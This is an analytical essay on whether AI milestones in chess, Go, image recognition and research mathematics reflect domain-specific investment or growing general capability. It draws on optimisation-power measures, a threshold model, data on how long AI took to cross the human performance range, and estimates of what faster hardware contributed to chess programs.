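# What AI milestones in single domains show about general capability

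## The two explanations and why dates alone cannot separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have caught up with people one activity at a time: draughts and chess in the 1990s, Go and image recognition in the 2010s, and more recently coding and parts of research mathematics. Researchers and journalists track this progress through milestones, each the first time an AI system matches or beats a stated human benchmark in one domain. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and Rogstad, in *Deep Blue*, count this as the first superhuman chess relative to the best player of the day. A recent and more contested case is OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns to handle unfamiliar environments.

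Both results set off much the same argument. Within days of Deep Blue's win, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, described people rushing to assure everyone that the victory had no bearing on the future of AI. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. In 2026, people rushed to the opposite conclusion. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's president closed a briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at or above human level in most intellectual tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% only with an adapter specific to OpenAI, and stated that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

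Two explanations could account for when AI milestones are reached. The investment explanation is that people chose to work on chess, then others chose Go, and each milestone was reached once enough had been invested in that domain. This investment consisted of compute, data and engineering that would not help in other domains. The general-capability explanation is that AI as a whole grows stronger and masters easier domains before harder ones. Both explanations can be true at once, in any proportion.

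The two explanations differ most in what they predict for domains where AI has not yet surpassed humans. If investment determines the dates, humans will stay ahead in any domain that nobody funds, but if general capability determines them, the lack of funding will make little difference.

### Narrow tools, general methods and general systems

A narrow tool, such as Deep Blue, is a system that its makers built or trained for one domain and that is useless outside it. According to the philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, such a program lacks the data and architecture needed to succeed at anything else. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov described a machine that evaluated 200 million moves a second and was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal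 Intelligence* (2007), used chess as a warning about definitions. Chess is hard for people, but a machine can play it mostly by brute-force search, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much intelligence it demands of a machine.

A general method is a training recipe that works in many domains but yields a separate system for each. The policy researcher Miles Brundage distinguished this from a method for building general systems in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in 2016, just before DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had argued that AlphaGo marked more general progress than Deep Blue because its techniques were general-purpose. Brundage agreed with much of this. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a score, had spread since 2013 from Atari video games to robotics and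 dialogue, with little or no hand-tuning. But he argued that the field had mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems". General approaches for building general systems would need transfer, in which training in one domain improves performance in another, and he thought they had not yet had their breakthrough.

The Atari results show how the confusion arises. By early 2016 the average score across dozens of games was around 600%, on a scale where 100% is human performance. Each game had its own separately trained network, and a network that had mastered one game was of no use in the next. Because the average combines scores from so many games, it can be mistaken for a measure of breadth.

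A general system is a single trained model that performs many different tasks with the same weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Astra is an example of a general system. Goldstuck reports OpenAI's claims that the same model fills in forms, works through spreadsheets, writes software and does research online.

Lists of milestones tend to mix these kinds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) plots AI performance against human performance on well-known benchmarks from 1998 to 2024, including handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet) and difficult science questions (GPQA). According to the chart's caption, some of the earlier results came from models that are not general-purpose. The kind of system therefore changes along the chart as well as the score, and the dates alone do not show where the kind of system changes.

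### Optimisation power

To explain how a machine can be superhuman at chess and still not very intelligent, it helps to have a measure of success that applies in any domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by preference. Count the ones that are at least as good as the outcome the system reached, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the less likely it is that chance would have done as well. A logarithm to base 2 turns the share into bits:

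optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes. A system that reaches the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. If it reaches the 32nd best, the target is 32 in 1,024, or 1 in 32, and the power is 5 bits. Each additional bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to about one in a million. If the outcomes are continuous, Yudkowsky replaces the count with a measure over the space.

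Almost any random sequence of legal moves would lose to a world chess champion, yet Deep Blue won. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky adds that an onlooker could find it easier to predict Deep Blue's win than its moves. He treats this as typical of optimisation, where the outcome is easier to foresee than the steps that lead to it.

Bits have a drawback as a measure for comparing domains. Under another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a commenter described a program that has to output 10 million binary digits with no two neighbours alike. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Ten million digits that play as a pleasant song are worth fewer bits, because many more strings qualify. Yet the song is harder to produce, since a few lines of code can output the alternating string. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string only seems easy because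 a person sees the short program at once. A searcher who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed would find the alternating string harder to produce than the song.

That reply defends bits as a measure of rarity, while conceding that a bit in one domain may take far more ingenuity than a bit in another. The number of bits also depends on the choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposals that begins with Yudkowsky's, makes this choice explicit as a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. Deep Blue scores fewer bits if the default is a decent club player's moves rather than random legal moves. Adding up bits across chess, Go and coding therefore doesn't measure general capability.

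In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation is the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes, which Deep Blue had on a chessboard. "Cross-domain" means that this power extends across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which also optimises across many domains but far more slowly and wastefully.

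A chess engine scores high on optimisation power within its domain and low on everything the longer phrase adds. Given a contract or a leaking pipe, it does no better than chance, which is zero bits. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence*, Deep Blue was the better optimiser at chess, but Kasparov would have beaten it in almost any other relevant domain. Even in chess, the rules protect the engine from most of what an intelligent opponent might try. Yudkowsky remarks in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is creative rather than illegal, and he did not want a definition of intelligence limited to one narrow problem.

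*Optimization* suggests measuring a system's efficiency either by dividing its power by the resources it uses or by asking how much earlier thought somebody had to put in to get the same result. By the second measure, IBM's engineers and their knowledge of chess deserve part of the credit for each of Deep Blue's wins. The AI researcher François Chollet later put a similar idea at the centre of his definition of intelligence.

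There is no settled way to do the accounting. Yudkowsky himself called division by resources naive. If one mind gets 40 bits out of a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the 80-bit mind is probably the better design. The economist Robin Hanson suggested using a production function instead, a formula that gives a system's output on a task from its inputs and features. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for a mind when an observer cannot assign values to its preferences and internal resources. The difficulty is smaller for milestones, because the task and the benchmark are fixed in advance, and Hanson's suggestion is more useful there than division by resources.

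A system that met Yudkowsky's whole definition would be a general-purpose optimiser that could efficiently reach chosen outcomes in many domains, including ones nobody had prepared it for. A run of milestones might mean that AI is getting closer to such a system, or that the world has a growing number of narrow tools.

### A threshold model

A very simple production function is enough to show why the dates do not decide between these readings. It is an illustration only. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented, apart from the year 1997. AI passes domain d in the first year t in which

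a_d × G(t) + S_d(t) ≥ H_d

Here G(t) is the general capability of AI systems in year t, and a_d is how much performance in domain d depends on it. S_d(t) is domain-specific investment, measured in the points of performance it adds. H_d is the human benchmark.

In world A there is no general capability, so G is zero. Every human benchmark is 10. Investment in a domain grows by 1 point a year starting when somebody takes an interest in it, which is 1987 for the first domain, 2010 for the second and 2015 for the third. In world B nobody invests in any particular domain, so every S_d is zero. Every a_d is 1, and G grows by 1 point a year from 1987. The benchmarks for the three domains are 10, 33 and 38. A fourth domain, which nobody in either world invests in, has a benchmark of 10 in world A and 35 in world B.

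| Domain | World A: investment starts | World A: AI passes in | World B: benchmark H | World B: AI passes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1987 | 1997 | 10 | 1997 |
| Second domain | 2010 | 2020 | 33 | 2020 |
| Third domain | 2015 | 2025 | 38 | 2025 |
| Neglected domain | never | never | 35 | 2022 |

A historian who had only the three dates could not tell which world produced them. We can choose a starting year for each domain in world A and a benchmark for each domain in world B, so either world can be made to match any three dates. The same is true of thirty dates, so a longer list of milestones does not help unless it comes with some independent measurement of investment or difficulty.

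A mixture of the two explanations also fits the dates. Suppose G grows by half a point a year from 1987, reaching 5 in 1997, 16.5 in 2020 and 19 in 2025, and the three benchmarks are 10, 20 and 20. If developers add 5, 3.5 and 1 points of targeted investment in those years, AI passes the three domains on the same dates as before. Without the investment, it would have passed chess in 2007 and the other two in 2027. In 2027 it would also pass a neglected domain with a benchmark of 20. Investment therefore changes the order and brings the dates forward, but AI still passes a domain that nobody works on, only later.

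Developers create a practical counterpart to the mixed case when they train a general system further for chosen domains. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from the company Noeri, describes an example. Noeri took DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model with open weights, and adapted the data, the model and the harness (the software that feeds a model its tasks and runs its actions) to eight uses in fields such as law, finance and drug discovery. On a legal benchmark from the firm Harvey, Noeri reports a score of 40.5% for the adapted system and 18.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, a much more widely used general model. These are Noeri's figures for its own product. Even if they are accurate, the gap between the two systems does not measure S_d, which would require comparing the adapted system with the unadapted DeepSeek model.

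A good general method makes S_d easier to raise in many domains at once without changing G. Cheaper computer chips do the same. Milestones could therefore arrive in quick succession even if every tool were narrow, because each tool had become easier to build, so a cluster of dates is weak evidence of a general system.

Investment is also hard to treat as an independent cause, because people choose when to invest and prefer projects that look likely to succeed. Brundage suggested that AlphaGo perhaps only became worth attempting around 2016, once the hardware was good enough. If developers wait until rising general capability has brought a domain within reach and then fund the remaining work, every milestone will come just after a large project. The record will look like world A even though G determined the timing. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires knowing what the same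 investment would have achieved ten years earlier.

Rearranging the inequality gives a more constructive result. At the moment AI passes a domain, the contribution of general capability is whatever the investment leaves unexplained:

a_d × G(t) = H_d − S_d(t)

The right-hand side is zero at every milestone in world A and equals the whole benchmark in world B. In 2016 Brundage advised adjusting for hardware, data and effort before drawing conclusions from a milestone, which amounts to estimating this remainder. He discounted AlphaGo slightly because it was the work of an unusually large team with unusually large computers. He wrote that he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari algorithm to Go and got the same result. His earlier paper *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) called for the data needed for such adjustments, including publication counts and funding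 trends for the various sub-fields.

The two worlds differ most in the neglected domain, which AI passes in 2022 if the general-capability explanation is right and never passes if the investment explanation is right. But defenders of either explanation can account for a result that counts against it. If AI has not passed the domain by 2026, a defender of the general-capability explanation can say that the benchmark's difficulty must be 45 rather than 35. If AI did pass it in 2022, a defender of the investment explanation can say that the domain was never really neglected, because the training data contained plenty of relevant material. Neither reply is unreasonable, but both are much harder to defend if somebody estimates the domain's difficulty and checks the training data before the result is known.

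Other tests do not require an untouched domain. Researchers can check how much each additional domain costs, whether training in one domain improves performance in another, and whether scores in different domains rise together, a pattern statisticians summarise as a general factor. Lower costs and correlated scores can both appear without a general system, because a general method can make new domains cheaper and cheap chips can raise many scores at once. Transfer is harder to produce without one, because separate tools cannot learn from each other's training.

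| | Investment only | General capability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected domains | AI never passes them | AI passes them in order of difficulty | AI passes them, but later than equally hard domains with investment |
| Cost per new domain | Each domain needs its own data and engineering | Little beyond the cost of running the existing system | Low for fair performance, higher for the best |
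| Transfer | Training in one domain leaves the others unchanged | Training in one domain improves the others | Some gains spread and some stay local |
| Correlation | Scores follow spending in each domain | Scores rise together, whatever the spending in each domain | Scores rise together, with peaks where developers aimed |

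## How long AI took to cross the human range in each domain

Chess programs could beat beginners decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A domain's human range is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human, and its crossing time is the number of years AI takes to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Crossing times are further evidence about what drives progress. If the best people are only slightly more capable than the worst, a small rise in AI's general capability should take it across the range quickly. If the range is wide, or if each domain needs its own slow engineering, crossing should take a long time.

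AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled most of the crossing times below.

| Domain | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | Elo rating of 800, 1957 | Rating above the best human's, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | 30 kyu, before 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
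| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below the average eye specialist, 1996 | Level with eye specialists, 2016 | 20 by these dates, "around ten" in the source |
| StarCraft | Somebody who has recently learned the game, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 |

The word "beginner" means something different in almost every row. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines it as an Elo rating of 800. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins, and the highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The start date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to have given a source for it. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and the best human rating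 was 2,851. AI Impacts did not use 1997 because Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov that year did not prove that it deserved a higher rating than he did. The crossing took 49 years if it ended in 2006, or 40 if it ended in 1997.

By 1987, Go programs had passed 30 kyu, the level at which human players start, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Her evidence is informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs did not play in rated tournaments. The date when programs surpassed the best human player must also be inferred. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but a three-game match is too short to show which side was stronger. A version from that October then beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win at least 11% of games against Ke Jie, the October version should have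 won at least half, assuming that strength against one opponent carries over to another.

The evidence for draughts is weaker at both ends of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) supports its case for a beginner-level program in 1956 partly by noting that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when the company showed Arthur Samuel's program to its shareholders. The program did beat Robert Nealey in the early 1960s, and he won the Connecticut state title in 1966. At the top end, the program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley. It became champion in 1994 because he withdrew with pancreatic cancer after they had drawn six games.

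For StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, Korzekwa (2020) got the impression from private conversations with people who write bots that a bot could have beaten a newcomer as early as 1998. The end point is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which in 2018 beat a professional who had apparently placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. However, AlphaStar played StarCraft II rather than the original game that the 1998 bots played, and it had not passed the best humans. A later version reached the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so over a hundred of them may still have ranked above it. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought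 they were mostly right.

ImageNet, the outlier, tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph, with five guesses per picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its untrained human scores from five people, AI Impacts researchers and their friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The neural network AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The trained human was an annotator who practised on a few hundred pictures and then got 94.9% right. A program beat that score in 2015, three years after AlexNet passed the untrained median.

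Small changes to these baselines move the dates. The 2011 winning program had already matched the weakest of the five people, and AlexNet had not yet matched the strongest. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later, similar measurement, counts the annotator as an average human rather than a trained one and dates the crossing from 2013 to 2017, which is still a short time.

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* includes no data on beginners. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with eight specialists. Johnson gives the duration as about ten years, although her dates are twenty years apart.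 Progress was also uneven. Three algorithms published between 2007 and 2016 correctly cleared between 59% and 77% of healthy eyes, a smaller share than the 1996 algorithm did, though the teams used different sets of pictures.

Crossings that began later are shorter in the table, partly because it includes only finished crossings. A list compiled in 2020, for example, would leave out a thirty-year crossing that began in 2012, because it wouldn't finish until 2042. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence that AI is speeding up than it might seem.

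### The village idiot and Einstein

These records bear on an argument that Yudkowsky started in 2008. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew two scales of intelligence. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The second, which he thought people needed for reasoning about AI, places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein near the left end, the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right.

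The drawing has no time axis, but many readers treated it as a timeline. In the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that, on this reading, if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might reach the average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein on January 2nd. Alexander had once thought that Go fit this pattern. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But those six months were only the end of the more than 30 years that programs took to cross the human range, starting from the level of a 30-kyu beginner.

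Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, looked at the whole crossing and reached the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. She argued that narrow AI generally takes decades to cross the human range, that combining many slowly improving skills would probably not make overall performance rise much faster, and that there is no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. If so, general AI will need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

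The premise that narrow AI crosses the human range slowly is well supported only for games. Grace conceded that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, and that AI had crossed the range quickly in arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks. ImageNet, where AI passed the trained human later that year, is a narrow perceptual task. For her examples outside games, machine translation and automatic driving, Grace relied on impressions of gradual progress rather than measured crossings.

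The premise about combining skills is the soundest of the three. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and AI takes forty years to cross the human range in each, starting at different times. AI then takes at least forty years to cross the range for the whole job, whether performance depends on the average of the skills or on the weakest one. This holds even if all ten skills improve in step.

So the weight falls on the premise about general methods. The threshold model shows what it has to carry. If general capability and investment both add to performance at a steady rate, then

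crossing time = (H_top − H_bottom) ÷ (a_d × g + s_d)

Here H_top and H_bottom are the performance of the best human and the beginner, g is the yearly growth in general capability, and s_d is the yearly gain from investment in the domain. The crossing time alone doesn't show whether the range is wide or progress is slow, just as the date of a milestone doesn't show whether it came from general capability or investment. A range of 40 points takes 40 years to cross at 1 point a year, and so does a range of 10 points at a quarter of a point a year.

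Chess programs had little general capability to draw on, so the 49 years they took to cross the human range reflect the width of that range in chess and the pace of work on chess. Both could differ for a general system. Grace saw no clear reason to expect a faster pace, which was fair in 2015. One reason now is that developers can spend on a single general system what they would once have spread over dozens of separate tools, and every domain benefits.

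Grace herself had doubts about this premise. She thought progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from hardware, while general AI may depend on better algorithms or more data. She also thought the algorithms people think with might gain far more from extra hardware than chess programs, which gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling.

She estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a brain is worth about 300 Elo points in chess. On a log scale, a doubling is about 7 standard deviations of human brain size. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 1/3, so a doubling should add roughly 2 standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half the variation in chess performance, that should add about one standard deviation of performance, which is about 300 points.

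Raising a chess rating from 800 to 2,851 takes 34 to 68 doublings at the rate for chess programs, but only 7 at the rate Grace estimated for brains. If hardware doubled every two years and nothing else improved, 7 doublings would take 14 years, while 34 to 68 would take at least 68 years. Grace's estimate is fragile because it uses a correlation among living people to predict the effect of doubling brain size. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, the largest brain was less than one and a half times the size of the smallest. Grace called the correlations problematic but suggestive.

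### Practice and general ability

The main objection to Grace's inference comes from a reader's comment under her post. A strong chess player is usually both clever and very well trained, and the gap in skill between a beginner and Kasparov may come mostly from training.

The commenter put this in terms of neural networks. If a model trained on general text is trained further on questions about British history, its history score jumps. Models without the extra training might need twenty years of AI progress to match that score, but those years would measure the value of the extra training, not how wide a range general ability covers. The commenter wanted a measurement that holds task-specific training constant and varies only the general part.

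The records fit this objection fairly well. AI took decades to cross the range between a player rated 800 and a world champion, who are separated by years of study. It took three years on ImageNet, where the annotator differed from an untrained person by a few hundred practice pictures. Two cases prove little, especially since the ImageNet crossing coincided with the arrival of deep neural networks. But the commenter added that people may choose games like chess for competition because practice improves performance in them. If so, the best-documented domains are also the ones with the widest ranges.

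AI Impacts itself acknowledges in *The range of human intelligence* that general intelligence may behave differently from narrow skills, for example because training matters less to it. This objection removes most of the evidence that chess seemed to give about general AI, but it doesn't show that general AI would cross the human range quickly.

### Why the range might be wide

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried several ways of reconciling them. He had doubts about all of them.

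One explanation, from AI Impacts, is that harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people whose brains share almost the same design can still perform very differently. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or improve. AI Impacts concluded that variation between people is weak evidence about the pace of AI in either direction. Alexander thought this didn't address the main puzzle. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein, and he wanted to know why AI didn't cross the smaller gap quickly.

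Another possibility is that the human range in chess is very wide because brains are not built for the game. Alexander imagined a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, while a few masters discover how to use much more of the brain's real power.

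Multiplication shows that a poor fit between brain and task can also have the opposite effect. According to the 2025 essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Every human is so bad at this that the differences between them hardly matter. Chess falls in between because it rewards both strategic judgement, which some brains do fairly well, and searching through thousands of lines of play, which they don't. Alexander's own counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing and moving. Brains evolved to do both, yet in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

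Alexander drew a different explanation from self-driving cars. They already had better reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. The average ability of such a system can stay within the human range for years even when few of its separate abilities are in that range. Alexander accepted that this happens, but he was still surprised by how often abilities far above and far below human level average out to something within the range of human variation.

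Alexander had asked a similar question about why a machine's millions of moves a second and a human's good heuristics so often work about equally well. One of his readers, alexsloat, replied that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where either could win, which is why nobody holds a human-versus-computer contest in compiling spreadsheets.

This selection effect can make typical crossings look longer than they are. Suppose each crossing takes 2 years in half of all domains and 40 years in the other half, with starting dates spread evenly over time. At any given moment, about twenty slow domains will be mid-crossing for every fast one. Contests are worth holding in domains that are mid-crossing, so those domains have good records.

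Alexander also considered that the human range might be enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimp 20, the village idiot might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimp's level could then need another fifty to pass Einstein. But evolution got from chimp-like ancestors to humans quickly, so if the range is that wide, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander admitted that this had not been true of chess engines and self-driving cars, where every improvement took a lot of effort.

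### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, which he attributed partly to youthful idealism. But he noted that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He later confirmed that his concession was about how long AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

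People who replied disagreed about whether language models test the claim at all. Some had never read the chart as a forecast. They thought it showed how much room there is above Einstein, which doesn't depend on what happens below him. Others had understood Yudkowsky, from discussions at the time, to expect AI to go from almost useless to overpowering humanity in days, weeks or months. Several years of roughly human-level models looked to them like a plain failure of that forecast.

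A more interesting defence is that progress through the human range has been slow because of the way developers train language models. The models learn by imitating human text. Text by ordinary people is easy to collect in bulk, so a model reaches roughly ordinary performance in one training run. But there is little text that would teach it to think like the best people, and each further step takes new research. If so, a system that learned in some other way might still cross the range quickly.

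One critic answered that the measurements don't show the slowdown this account implies, because progress on measures such as the length of task a model can complete had continued smoothly after the early years of scaling up on text, and had perhaps even sped up. The defender replied that those measurements compare successive models, whereas his claim was about how far a single training run gets.

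Another reply suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. Others observed, much as Alexander had about cars, that the models were below the village idiot in some respects and past Einstein in others, so a single point on a line describes them badly. That seems right, and it weakens both readings of the chart, because a model with no single level has no single time at which it crosses the human range. A separate crossing time for each domain still makes sense if somebody has measured both ends of the human range in that domain.

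### FrontierMath Tier 4

General systems seem to have moved fastest in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissioned hundreds of unpublished problems from mathematicians for a test called FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the test.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Soon afterwards, Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

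The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original 50, of which 48 were private and counted towards the score. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. By June 2026 it had found errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. That left 43, of which 41 are private, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of the 41 were solved.

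The corrections account for some of the jump. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the last record on the old set as 38%, or 18 of 48 problems. If all 19 faulty problems were private and none of them could earn a point, those 18 answers came from only 29 sound problems, which would be 62%. That is the extreme case, because some errors may not have stopped a model from scoring. Epoch AI had also increased the number of tokens (units of text) a model may read and write while solving a problem tenfold in November 2025. Still, the rise from about 5% to nearly all the problems is far too large for the corrections and the higher token limit to explain.

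Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done worse on the 20 problems that Epoch AI held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. GPT-5.2 Pro, the earlier record-holder in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, solved 50% and 18%. There are few problems in each group, but there is no sign of leaked answers in these results. They don't rule out heavy training on mathematics in general, which would still count as domain-specific investment if it didn't improve performance in other domains.

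All of Tier 4 lies near the top of the human range, in the part that only research mathematicians reach, so models did not cross the whole range in those fourteen months. Nobody has tested beginners on Tier 4, and there would be little point, since almost everyone would score zero. Models had been improving for years before one first solved a Tier 4 problem, and the score doesn't reflect those years.

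Steady progress in chess would also have produced a sudden rise in scores on some tests. Suppose a chess test written in the 1960s had consisted of long matches against fifty players rated from 2,650 to 2,850, with one point for each match won. According to AI Impacts' figures, chess programs gained an average of about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006. At that constant pace, a program would have scored zero until about 2000 and then reached full marks in about five years.

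Test writers choose such a narrow band because a test that current models already pass is useless to them. They aim just beyond what the models can do and retire the test once scores approach 100%. A chart of many such tests shows one steep line after another, even if the underlying ability is growing steadily.

A fairer comparison for Tier 4 is therefore with the top of the range in other domains. AI Impacts estimates that AI took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level at the quiz game Jeopardy to beating the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, and that crossing the whole human range probably took at least a decade. AlphaGo covered the last part of the range in Go in six months. Tier 4's fourteen months is therefore not unusual, even compared with narrow tools. Tier 4 differs in that a general system did it, one that also writes software and fills in forms.

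Epoch AI has already moved to harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. This is a different and much harder task than computing an answer somebody already knows. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the four other models solved none.

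## The compute, data and effort behind famous milestones

How quickly AI crosses the human range in a domain depends partly on how much computing power, data and staff time developers add along the way. To estimate how much these resources mattered to a single milestone, an analyst can list those behind the winning system, estimate how far they would have improved the previous system without any new ideas, and attribute the rest of the total gain to better methods.

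An advance in method can be specific to one domain, so the progress that compute, data and effort don't explain isn't all general capability. A more compact way of storing a chessboard in memory, for example, doesn't help a program translate French. Compute, in turn, isn't all domain-specific investment. Hardware gets cheaper for every use, and only the decision to fill a room with computers to play chess is specific to chess.

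### What faster computers bought in chess

Chess programs gained about 1,500 Elo points in some forty years, going from roughly 1300 to 2800. If computers doubled in speed every 1.5 to 2 years, they doubled 20 to 27 times in that period. Grace's figure for the value of a doubling is 30 to 60 points. The contribution of hardware then lies somewhere between

20 × 30 = 600 points and 27 × 60 = 1,620 points

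Hardware could account for 40% of the rise or for all of it, so chess programmers may have contributed most of the progress or almost none.

The figure of 30 to 60 points comes from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She took it from a rating list that compared versions of the chess program Rybka, which by then was stronger than any human. Faster computers helped weaker programs more. She cites a 1970s test in which versions of the program Belle that differed only in search depth played each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Searching one level deeper in the same time requires a computer about six times as fast, so each doubling of computer speed raised the rating by about 77 points (200 ÷ log₂ 6).

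If we use that higher figure for the lower part of the climb, hardware's share rises. Nine doublings at 77 points take a program from 1300 to 2000. The other 11 to 18 doublings, at 30 to 60 points each, add between 330 and 1,080 points. The total is 1,030 to 1,780 points, or at least two-thirds of the rise. But this estimate favors hardware, because it assumes programmers contributed nothing below 2000. If they did contribute, programs passed 2000 earlier, and more of the doublings came at the lower rate.

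Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how much the value of doubling computation varies within a single program. He repeatedly halved the computation that Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could use for each move. The first halving lowered its rating, initially 3302, by 14 points, and the last halving alone lowered it by 335. Any calculation that uses one value for every doubling is therefore rough.

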